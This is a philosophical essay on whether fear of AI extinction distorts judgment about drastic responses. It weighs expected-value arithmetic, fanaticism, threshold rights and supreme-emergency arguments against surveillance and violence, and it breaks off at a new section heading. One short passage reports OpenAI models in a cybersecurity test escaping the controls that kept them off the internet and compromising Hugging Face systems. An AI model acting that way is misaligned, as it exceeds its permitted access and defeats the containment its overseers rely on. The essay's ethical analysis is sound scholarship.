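# Could fear of AI catastrophe distort moral judgment about how to respond to it?

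## The worry, and what would count as distortion

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of them are thinking of superintelligence, a future AI that would far exceed the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. People debate whether they are right. A smaller debate concerns how the fear itself might affect moral judgment. Someone who expects everyone to die may come to approve of things they would otherwise reject, such as mass surveillance, the suspension of ordinary rights, or violence.

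A writer in the Winter 2025 edition of the British magazine New Humanist made the critics' case that fear can destroy the rule of law or, more quietly, turn law into tyranny. Frightened democracies, the writer argues, adopt emergency powers (legal authority to set aside ordinary rules and checks during a crisis) and keep them after the fear has passed. The writer borrows two ideas from social science to explain how this might happen with AI. One is the sacred value, a commitment that a person refuses to weigh against costs. The other is moral panic, in which members of an elite present something they privately fear as a public enemy, support their claims with shaky statistics, and rush legislators into passing laws that are hard to undo.

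The article's main example is a 2024 proposal for worldwide monitoring of the computing power that companies use to train advanced AI. Peter Thiel, an investor with stakes in several AI companies, derided it as a blueprint for totalitarianism. The New Humanist writer finds that hyperbolic, but notes that the researchers behind the proposal warned that it could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. The measure carried real dangers, but its proponents acknowledged them in print, which people in a panic don't usually do.

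The article offers little evidence that fear of AI has already damaged the law, and its writer doesn't really claim otherwise. Its worst case is hypothetical, something AI experts could do "in a future panic". Its account of existing law is fairly favourable. Elected bodies voted for the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to complain and concentrates on high-risk uses; the article's criticism is that the Act has no expiry date to force a rethink. The more interesting weakness is that the article introduces the worry with the words "If they're wrong", when frightened people could be entirely right about superintelligence and still support something terrible and useless.

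### Who is afraid, and how afraid

The fear starts from two ideas. The first is misalignment, the possibility that an AI system ends up with goals that differ from those its makers intended. The second is instrumental convergence, which means that more resources and fewer obstacles will probably help a system whatever its goal is. Humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. People in the field often summarize their view as "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

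Estimates of the risk vary enormously, and New Humanist collects several. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gave a 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years without strong regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below the odds of an asteroid strike. According to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, David Krueger, a researcher who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they cover different events and periods and rest on different assumptions. They are also judgments rather than measured frequencies.

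The fear extends to people who build AI and know it well. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which Time printed in full, ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI research, once automated, would speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and concludes that many employees are "terrified".

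The signers' request was modest for terrified people. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, to be used "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Some signers would go much further. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban, while a colleague, Dean Ball, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed. One count found that the signers included 1,095 of the roughly 26,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation, or about 4 percent, though many of them were senior. We don't know what the other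 96 percent think, since people decline to sign letters for many reasons.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes both men's worries as drawing on recent incidents. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Artem Dinaburg, chief scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, looked at the same incidents and saw security failures, for which better security practices may be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future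 and granted that alignment is harder than his own work.

By November some insiders doubted that their companies could ever release their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training of new models to stop entirely. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back" even to its own disadvantage. The sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so the story is good evidence that the fear exists inside these companies but not of how common it is.

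Outside evaluators have been calmer, though their reason isn't very reassuring. The evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's own account of the danger from misalignment in its models. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk as of July was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to the way Anthropic had trained the models. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised it as questioning the method while affirming that risk was low.

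That kind of reassurance lasts only as long as the limits do. A few weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access to company data, again rated catastrophic risk from the July models as low, this time from AI that does AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was by then developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. So there was little evidence to support emergency measures against the July 2026 models, but a good deal to support preparing for their successors.

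### Is it real, would it work, is it allowed?

Fear tends to make people treat three questions as one: whether the danger is real, whether the proposed response would reduce it, and whether the response is permissible, given what it does to people. The danger is so large and vivid that answering the first question can feel like answering the other two.

A person's p(doom), their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, doesn't show how much a particular measure would change that chance. Suppose the chance is 10 percent. A measure that lowers it to 5 percent reduces the risk fifty times as much as one that lowers it to 9.9 percent. A third measure might raise the risk, for example by driving the work into secret laboratories where nobody can inspect it.

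A response also doesn't become permissible just because it works. Threatening the families of AI engineers might slow research considerably, but hardly anyone thinks this makes it acceptable. Effectiveness matters mostly because a measure that hurts people can't be excused if it doesn't reduce the danger.

Agreeing that AI is dangerous does little to settle how to respond. Coxon and Hubinger publicly agreed about the threat in the same week, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. At least one of them may have chosen badly, but if so, the mistake wasn't about whether AI is dangerous.

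A clearer example of failure is a legislator who believes, correctly and on good evidence, that superintelligence could kill everyone, and votes for a permanent law that lets the police search any home computer without a warrant. The systems she fears are built in enormous data centres, so the searches find nothing that matters, while millions of people lose their privacy with no right of appeal. She is mistaken in thinking that her law reduces the danger and that she may impose it.

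*Distortion* is a change in moral judgment that fear produces and that the evidence about the danger and the response does not justify. *Warranted urgency* is readiness to act fast or accept large sacrifices when that evidence justifies doing so. Distortion requires both fear and a lack of justification. If the legislator had always wanted warrantless searches and used superintelligence as a pretext, her vote would be wrong, but fear would not have distorted her judgment. If fear had instead moved her to back prompt inspections of the largest data centres, with judges overseeing them and a date for review, it would have changed her judgment but, as far as the evidence goes, not made it worse.

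Under these definitions, whether a judgment is distorted depends on the evidence people had when they made it, not on how things turned out. Some expensive precautions taken in 2026 may have been warranted even if superintelligence proves harmless, just as a family that never has a fire was not foolish to insure its house. Approving of a drastic measure also does not by itself show distortion. Calm people disagree about whether it is ever permissible to override rights to prevent a disaster, and someone can hold an extreme view on that question for reasons unrelated to fear.

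### Frightened people can be right

Critics sometimes treat the source of the fear as an argument against it. A writer for Human Progress, for example, compares today's AI criticism with the horror stories of H.P. Lovecraft, whose monsters the writer interprets as expressing anxiety about the growth of knowledge. The resemblance may be real, and it might help explain why some people find the idea of an AI apocalypse gripping. But whether a company can control the systems it trains depends on the systems and the training, not on where the fear came from. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy.

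The suspicion still has some merit. If a person would have held a belief whether or not it was true, then their holding it is no evidence for it. A walker who is terrified of snakes and jumps at every rustle gives his companions no reason to expect a snake, but they still have to look in the grass because sometimes there is one. The origin of a belief affects how much weight other people should give the believer's word. They need to check the reasons separately, such as what the models did at Hugging Face and whether anyone can reliably stop the next ones from doing it. The same discount applies to people who are not afraid. Thiel has money in AI companies, as New Humanist observes, and so do many people who think the danger is exaggerated, but their financial interest doesn't make them wrong.

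The effects of spreading a belief are separate from its truth, which is a problem for the related argument that this belief must be false, or at least that nobody should accept it, because someone could use it to excuse violence. That risk is no longer purely theoretical since the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI. New Humanist notes that radical environmentalists turned to sabotage decades ago, and that Plowshares activists damaged nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Those actions had no bearing on whether pollution was harmful or nuclear war was survivable. The risk of violence is a good reason for people who warn about AI to be careful how they do it, and to say explicitly what does not follow from the warning.

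### Overreaction and complacency

Judgment can fail through overreaction or complacency. Overreaction means accepting a measure whose drawbacks, or whose wrongs to people, are greater than the danger and the measure's effect on it could justify. Complacency means failing to take a measure that is justified on those grounds.

New Humanist warns about panic but also discusses complacency. It cites an investigation by two campaign groups, which found that industry pressure had weakened the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also describes a 2024 Californian bill on catastrophic harms from AI, which four in five Americans supported and which company lobbying helped to defeat. Financial interests explain much of this, but fear may also play a part, since a person who finds the thought of extinction unbearable can get relief by dismissing it as silly. That would be distortion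 by the definition above, even though it leads to inaction.

The New Humanist writer ends by calling tyranny "every bit as dangerous" as catastrophe, which is hard to defend as a general claim. Extinction is permanent, whereas people can repeal a bad law, even if it takes decades. The claim is much stronger for a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, because a permanent loss of freedom on that scale would itself be an existential risk. But a repressive law harms people from the day it takes effect, while extinction is only a possibility. These considerations don't support a simple rule such as "when in doubt, act" or "when in doubt, wait".

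Seeking a midpoint between two extremes doesn't yield one either. Daniel Faggella, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the open letter, sees international tyranny and uncontrollable AI let loose in all directions as two terrible extremes, and welcomes the letter as a move towards the middle. This seems a fair description of the letter, but seeking the middle would fail as a method because a society can make both errors at the same time. The imaginary legislator's country overreacts to people with home computers while doing nothing about the data centres.

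### What different kinds of evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions and shows whether fear was at work. Philosophers can ask whether any danger would be large enough to make it permissible to override people's rights if the facts were as bad as feared, but their arguments can't show whether someone who finds them convincing is reasoning or just frightened. Experiments are the best tool available for detecting the influence of fear, because a researcher can frighten one group, leave another alone and compare their answers. But a few minutes of unease in a study is very different from believing for years that one's children will not grow up.

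Historians can trace what governments did out of fear of earlier catastrophes and how long the measures lasted. But this record is skewed, because people remember the panics, whereas when a precaution works, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning is easy to mistake for a false alarm. Published proposals, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of universal surveillance, are evidence of what informed people will defend in writing, and readers can check whether they cover effectiveness and permissibility or only danger. Attacks show that some people act on the fear violently, but not how often it leads to violence, because nobody has counted the people who share the attackers' beliefs and harm no one. The habits and rules of people who accept the danger but reject such methods are also evidence. If they can say in advance which responses they would refuse, and still refuse them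 as their alarm grows, then fear of this size does not have to distort moral judgment.

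## Philosophical arguments: can a large enough danger override rights?

Nearly everyone accepts that emergencies change what people may do. A passer-by may smash a window to get a child out of a burning house, and a port may hold a ship whose crew has plague. People who argue for drastic action against AI extend this idea to a danger so large that hardly any limit seems worth respecting. Some philosophers defend such action by weighing the size and probability of the loss against the burdens of preventing it. Others hold that such calculations can't normally override rights, but that rights give way when the harm is extreme enough.

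### Tiny probabilities, enormous numbers

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has the same expected value as saving five people for certain. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) is the best-known application of this idea to human extinction. It borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because a surviving 1 percent could rebuild and civilisation might last for a billion years.

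Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, it will hold 10¹⁶ lives. He concludes that lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

A second calculation adds descendants who spread through space and live as software. Bostrom estimates that there could be at least 10⁵² such lives of ordinary length. He gives that estimate a 1 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰. Lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³⁰ lives, but his article gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. A reader raised this on an effective altruism forum, under the title *help me understand this expected value calculation*,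 and got the reply that Bostrom seemed to have underestimated his own result by a factor of ten billion.

The error makes the published case weaker than it should be, so correcting it doesn't hurt the conclusion. It also makes no practical difference, because either figure would support Bostrom's suggestion that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Since the argument holds despite an error of a factor of ten billion, it depends very little on measurement.

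The argument depends heavily on assumptions about value. Bostrom assumes, as a simplification, that the value of lives adds up, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they would have existed anyway. Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring happy people into existence could leave possible future people out of the sum. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 80 lives. That is a good reason to take a harmless action, but it does little to justify a terrible one.

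David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of how much future generations would gain from reducing extinction risk are inflated. One way to inflate them is to ignore later dangers. Suppose that every century humanity survives is equally valuable, and that the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk altogether raises that to only five, because the later risks remain. The gain would still be one century if the risk in every century were higher or lower. With a higher risk, removing this century's share improves humanity's chance of surviving the century by more, but humanity can expect fewer centuries afterwards.

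The astronomical figures hold only if the danger is temporary. Bostrom has reasons to think it is, since a technologically mature civilisation could have colonies beyond the reach of any one disaster, fewer dangerous inventions left to make, and superintelligent advice. Many people who fear AI similarly expect a single dangerous period followed by safety. They may be right, but then the huge numbers depend on a forecast about millions of years.

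A more practical difficulty is that nobody can tell whether an act that changes existential risk by as little as 10⁻⁸ raises or lowers it. Bostrom observes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change total existential risk, up or down, by enough to matter more than the lives themselves. If even an act that benign might increase the risk, a person planning a blockade or a break-in can't be very confident that theirs would reduce it.

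### Fanaticism, and why many worriers disown it

Decision theorists call a rule for making choices *fanatical* if, for any certain good and any probability, however tiny, the rule prefers that probability of a large enough prize to the certain good. Ranking options by expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. In a puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and makes a threat so vast that even a minuscule chance that it is sincere seems to justify paying.

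Calling a rule fanatical doesn't refute it. Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that a theory that isn't fanatical must either sometimes pass up unlimited gains to avoid the slightest extra risk, or rank options inconsistently, so that A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C. Many people would still rather accept one of these problems than hand their savings to the mugger.

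People who put the risk from AI at 10 percent or more say that none of this applies to them. Nobody would call a traveller fanatical for refusing to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Yudkowsky has long insisted that his case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on small probabilities. Nor does the case depend on counting future software minds or people in distant galaxies, since the lives of 8 billion people are already at stake.

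This is a good answer about the danger, but it doesn't cover every response to the danger. Someone might reasonably believe that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and that his own act of sabotage has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Counting only people now alive, the sabotage would save eight lives in expectation. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, it would save ten million, and as in the mugger's case, a huge payoff makes up for a tiny chance of success. A major government has a much better chance of making a difference, so its decisions can avoid fanaticism where a lone individual's may not.

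### Eighty million expected lives

If 8 billion people are alive and a government measure with a real chance of working cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. That would justify enormous expense, and it might seem to justify a good deal of coercion too.

But suppose the measure has only a one in ten chance of having this effect. Its expected benefit falls to 8 million lives. Suppose also that it requires enough monitoring and policing to add one percentage point to the risk of a permanent tyranny. This added risk arises even if the measure fails, because the government sets up the monitoring and policing either way. Whether the expected benefit outweighs the added risk then depends on how bad such a tyranny would be compared with extinction.

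| | No added risk of tyranny | Tyranny a quarter as bad as extinction | Tyranny as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to work | +80 million | +60 million | 0 |
| One chance in ten of working | +8 million | −12 million | −72 million |

With a one-in-ten chance of success, the measure does more harm than good if permanent tyranny is more than a tenth as bad as extinction. Many people who rank existential risk above everything else would consider permanent tyranny far worse than that. Bostrom considers an irreversibly ruined future comparable in seriousness to extinction, and Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, count universal oppression as an existential catastrophe if humanity could never recover from it.

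The inputs are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the measure added only a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of tyranny, it would come out ahead in every cell. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term *response risk* for the harm that a measure against a danger may itself cause, and they think the study of existential risk carries a lot of it. A writer for the Independent Institute similarly warns that a state that gains power to fend off existential threats may become one itself.

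If we count future generations again, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth 100 trillion lives instead of 80 million. But the harm from permanent tyranny grows by the same factor, because it would damage the same future, and no entry in the table changes its sign. So enormous stakes don't by themselves favour drastic measures over cautious ones, as long as the drastic measures carry their own chance of permanent disaster.

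The result is different for temporary harms. Suppose the measure adds no risk of tyranny but kills 10 million innocent people and has a one in ten chance of working. If only people alive today count, it kills more people than it can be expected to save. But when future people are included, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives, it can be expected to save 10 trillion, a million times the number it kills.

### Torres's charge

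Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to work on existential risk and became one of the field's fiercest critics. In two 2021 essays, in Aeon and Current Affairs, Torres argued that longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, could be used to justify atrocity. Torres reasoned that longtermism weighs a future of almost unlimited value against the comparatively few people alive today, and that earlier utopian movements killed on a vast scale with less at stake.

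Torres draws on an example by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the American president that a madman somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday device, with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and that nobody knows who or where he is. A president who took Bostrom's sum literally would multiply 10¹⁶ lives by one millionth and get an expected loss of ten billion lives, far more than the roughly 80 million people who would die if everyone in Germany were killed. Häggström offered the example as a reason to be uneasy about this reasoning.

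Most people think destroying Germany would be wrong because it would murder 80 million people, and they don't need a forecast of its side effects to know that. So it isn't enough for a defender to reply that the president has left side effects out. The reply is surely true, since the attack might start a wider nuclear war, wreck the cooperation humanity needs to survive, and teach every other state to strike first, which would raise the total risk. In real cases, such omissions are probably the most common mistake.

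The better reply is that very few longtermists use the sum alone to decide what anyone may do. Bostrom calls his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at best "a rule of thumb" and says that there are other moral ends. He presents it chiefly as a guide for altruists choosing where to direct their efforts. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), rejects harming people for the sake of the long run, and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), warns readers against thinking they may do whatever it takes. Torres's charge is accurate about what the arithmetic would permit without other constraints, but it is unfair as a description of what these writers recommend.

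A frightened person might still accept the calculation and ignore the restraint meant to limit it. Cremer and Kemp ask how their field can keep its catastrophes from being "misused to justify dangerous actions", and say it has no established answer. Giving up longtermism wouldn't remove the temptation to justify such actions. If killing a million people were certain to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about eighty lives in expectation for each person killed, even counting only people alive today. Anyone who objects to the killing therefore needs a view about rights.

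### Rights with a threshold

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about better results. This position is hardest to defend when following it leads to disaster. In the stock example, a nuclear device will kill a great many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists six responses and finds only two plausible. One is absolutism, the view that torture is wrong whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but he wrote before humans had the means to destroy the world.

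The other is *threshold deontology*, the view that we must respect rights even when breaking them would do more good, unless the harm at stake passes some very high level. In a simple version that level is the same for every right, while in a sliding version it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The sliding version fits ordinary judgments about AI much better, because inspecting a company's data centre, reading everybody's messages and killing an engineer differ greatly in seriousness, and it would be strange if the same amount of danger made all three permissible.

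Critics find thresholds arbitrary and ask why saving a thousand lives should justify torture when saving nine hundred would not. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are foreign to deontology and were added only to save it from devastating counterexamples. Thresholds can also produce strange results. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might seem permissible to push one more person into danger so that the torturer may then save everybody. A defender can reply that many real distinctions have blurred edges, and that noon clearly differs from midnight even though night begins at no exact moment. That reply works for cases far from the threshold, but it is less help to a government deciding how to respond to a danger whose probability some experts put at 5 percent and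 others at more than half.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem than vagueness when applying a threshold to AI. In the stock examples, the bomb is real and torture will work, and deontologists have only recently begun to examine cases where neither is certain. So it isn't obvious which number to compare with the threshold. It could be the 8 billion lives at stake, the 800 million expected deaths if the risk is 10 percent, or the 8 million lives that the measure in the earlier example saves on average. If it is the first, every measure against AI passes, including useless ones. The third makes the most sense, because only the harm a violation prevents could excuse it. A person can therefore agree that extinction is far over any threshold without agreeing that a particular measure against it is justified.

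The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's moral permission to pursue their own projects may also give way when the consequences become bad enough. A company's freedom to train whatever AI it likes is a natural candidate. The 8 billion people its work may endanger have rights too. If the company really is exposing them to a one-in-ten chance of death without their consent, a law that stops it protects rights more than it overrides them. This argument supports firm restrictions only on the people who create the danger.

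### Supreme emergency

The most influential account of when extreme danger lifts a moral prohibition comes from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) considered Britain's decision to bomb German cities, deliberately killing civilians, when a Nazi victory looked close. He concluded, hesitantly, that the bombing could be justified at first. He called such a situation a *supreme emergency*, which requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Leaders may then do what is necessary to avert it, provided they don't bring on something worse, but they still carry the guilt of having done wrong. Walzer also thought the emergency had passed long before the bombing reached its height, so it could not justify most of the civilian deaths.

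Human extinction is horrifying enough, but imminence is harder to establish. METR's evaluators judged the risk from the July 2026 models to be low, and the most fearful insiders are thinking mainly of later systems. A defender of emergency measures can fairly respond that the last chance to prevent a disaster may be near even if the disaster is years away. If companies are about to hand AI research over to AI, people might lose control of it well before anyone dies. But the German army was visible across the Channel, whereas experts can only estimate when it would be too late to stop an AI system, and their estimates differ widely.

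Necessity is a stricter condition, and violence and the suspension of basic rights don't currently meet it, because governments have hardly tried most of the alternatives. They could still pass laws, inspect laboratories, require licences or negotiate with one another, and companies could hold back their own models. A narrower power could meet the condition later. For example, if an AI system were copying itself onto computers around the country, an order to shut down data centres that night might be the only thing that could work.

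In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer also argues that a state may attack first if it faces a sufficient threat, even when an enemy attack is not imminent. By a sufficient threat he means a manifest intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. AI companies are certainly preparing, and waiting may well be dangerous, but hardly anyone thinks they intend to injure. They are more like a factory that may be leaking poison than like an army, and societies usually deal with dangerous factories through inspectors and courts.

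Two further points count against claiming the exemption lightly. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the exemption applies neutrally, so that one's enemies could claim it too. Rivals in AI surely would claim it. A government could cite the danger of extinction to justify seizing a rival's laboratories, and the rival could cite the same danger to justify racing ahead in secret. Walzer makes the second point in a preface he wrote after the invasion of Iraq. He allowed that weighing costs and benefits might have favoured the war, but only if one was optimistic about the costs, and he thought that leaders are not morally allowed such optimism when other people bear the risk.

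### Is there time to make laws?

Political theorists have already had much of this argument about climate change. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) divides a government's legitimacy into two parts. The foundational part is its ability to keep people safe. The contingent part is whether it uses power acceptably, judged by standards such as democracy and individual rights, which have varied across history. Usually a government can satisfy both. When an emergency forces a choice, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because dead people can't govern themselves or enjoy rights. He cites COVID-19 restrictions, which many liberal democracies treated as legitimate. He presents this as a warning and urges governments to act before a situation arises that only authoritarian power could resolve.

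Rights require survival, but it doesn't follow that every gain in the chance of survival takes priority over every right. If every such gain did, a government would never have a reason to stop increasing surveillance, because watching its citizens a little more closely could always make them a little safer. Mittiga avoids this problem by requiring that emergency powers be necessary, have a reasonable chance of ending the crisis, and go no further than the crisis requires.

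Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, deny that climate change meets such conditions. They argue that emergency powers exist to fill gaps when a danger is not only urgent but also sudden and temporary, so that ordinary legislation is impossible or inappropriate. Climate change is neither sudden nor temporary, so "there is time to make laws." They think people who want to bypass legislatures believe that democracy is unwilling to act, not that it is unable to, and that their impatience amounts to a rejection of democracy. Lazar and Wallace add that no single state could plead necessity when success depends on what other major states do. They also doubt that concentrated power works well, because it cuts leaders off from bad news, and mention Chinese officials who switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose.

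In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) complains that his critics have misread him, and agrees that emergency powers are dangerous and need strict limits. But he rejects the requirement that an emergency be sudden and temporary. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will probably strike the Earth towards the end of the century, and that only decades of effort, starting now, can deflect it. He thinks this would count as an emergency even though it is slow. He also doubts that existing Western democracies are the best that people can do, and he places his hopes in disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with real legal authority.

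The asteroid example shows that a distant danger can require immediate action, but not that the action has to bypass legislatures, which can fund a space programme for decades. So Lazar and Wallace seem to have the stronger argument about powers, and Mittiga the stronger one about urgency. Some AI dangers could develop too fast for a parliament to respond, so parliaments have reason to write narrow shutdown powers in advance. But a permanent surveillance system would be meant to last for decades, which leaves time for a vote. The point about other states also applies to AI, though perhaps with less force, since only a few countries have frontier AI companies.

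Porter and Gibbons take the doubt about democracy further. They ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know which generation they belonged to, a version of John Rawls's method for working out what justice requires. Such people would badly want to avoid extinction. They would also know that voters are often ill-informed and irrational, and that elected politicians favour the short term. Porter and Gibbons conclude that this gives these people some reason, though not a decisive one, to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice and to allow experiments with other systems. They admit that nobody knows which political system would minimise the risk. This is a problem for their proposal, because if an experiment with undemocratic power failed, nobody might be able to end it.

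*Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (Slate, 2023) identifies a puzzle for governments that act early. Most theories of crisis government justify breaking the rules by pointing to an emergency that people could see and to the approval they gave afterwards. A government that successfully acts on a forecast prevents the disaster that would have shown its actions were needed.

Slate's paradox is a difficulty for anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously, and it should make people slower to mock a precaution because nothing happened. But a government that suspended elections over a danger that never existed could appeal to the paradox just as easily, since its citizens would also observe that nothing happened. Astronomers could check whether an asteroid had been a real danger by recalculating its old orbit, but there is no such calculation for an AI system that nobody built. The best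 substitute is evidence from before the ban, such as what weaker systems did under test, and a government that wanted to be believed would have to let outsiders examine that evidence.

### Is fear a way of seeing?

Two German-born philosophers of the twentieth century thought that people were in much more danger from a lack of fear than from the errors fear might cause.

Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), proposed a "heuristics of fear". He argued that people recognise an evil more easily than they define a good, and often learn what they value only when they see it under threat. Because remote dangers don't frighten people on their own, he thought people have a duty to imagine them and let themselves be moved. He also argued that when humanity's survival is at stake, people should give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones, because nobody has the right to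 gamble with the whole of mankind. Jonas partly anticipated Slate's paradox when he wrote that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things hadn't turned out so badly, since the purpose of the alarm was to prevent the disaster.

Günther Anders had made a related claim about nuclear weapons in *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956). He thought that people's ability to make things had exceeded their ability to imagine and feel what those things would do. In his view, a person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but is unmoved by a million. Anders called the result blindness to the apocalypse. He thought ordinary people were calm about the bomb because they failed to perceive the danger, and that they needed the courage to be afraid.

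The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), gives the opposite warning. Frightened people focus on the worst outcome and neglect its probability, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments. They also overlook the dangers of the remedy. Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary rule, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, is incoherent because doing nothing may cause serious harm too. Such a rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss others. He still accepts special precautions against catastrophe when nobody can assign probabilities, as long as people weigh the drawbacks. He worries most about restrictions that fall on an identifiable minority, since the majority then feels safer while others lose their freedom.

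Martha Nussbaum, in *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018), traces fear to infancy, when we are helpless and can survive only by making others serve us. She argues that fear remains self-centred in adults, pushes out concern for other people, and easily turns into blame. She doesn't deny that fear can be accurate or useful, but she thinks people should check it against the facts and others' interests before acting on it.

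These views conflict less than they seem to. Jonas and Anders are most convincing about the size of a loss, which a calm person may register only as a number. Sunstein's criticisms concern how likely the loss is and what would prevent it, and a vivid picture of the end of the world is not evidence about either. Jonas's preference for gloomy forecasts can't settle those questions, because there are gloomy forecasts about the remedies too. Someone who follows his rule has to take the prediction that a remedy will lead to permanent tyranny as seriously as the prediction of extinction.

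Nussbaum's charge that fear is self-centred only partly fits fear of AI. Many of the people most afraid of AI fear for their children or for everyone, and Anders wanted people to feel that kind of fear, on behalf of the world. But someone preoccupied with 8 billion deaths may also find it hard to give full weight to particular people, such as a single engineer or a family whose home the police have searched.

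The later thinking of both German philosophers gives some support to this worry. Jonas considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices that survival required, and he saw advantages in it. Anders went further. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, he declared that peaceful protest had become mere theatre. He argued that humanity was in a state of emergency and had a right to use violence in self-defence against those who threatened it with nuclear technology. His texts appeared with replies from other writers in a 1987 book whose German title means "Violence: yes or no".

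Anders may have seen the danger more clearly than most of his critics, but his argument still fails the test of necessity. He gives almost no reason to think that threatening people would have made anyone safer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty, signed in December 1987, to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

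## The historical record: what earlier fears of catastrophe were used to justify

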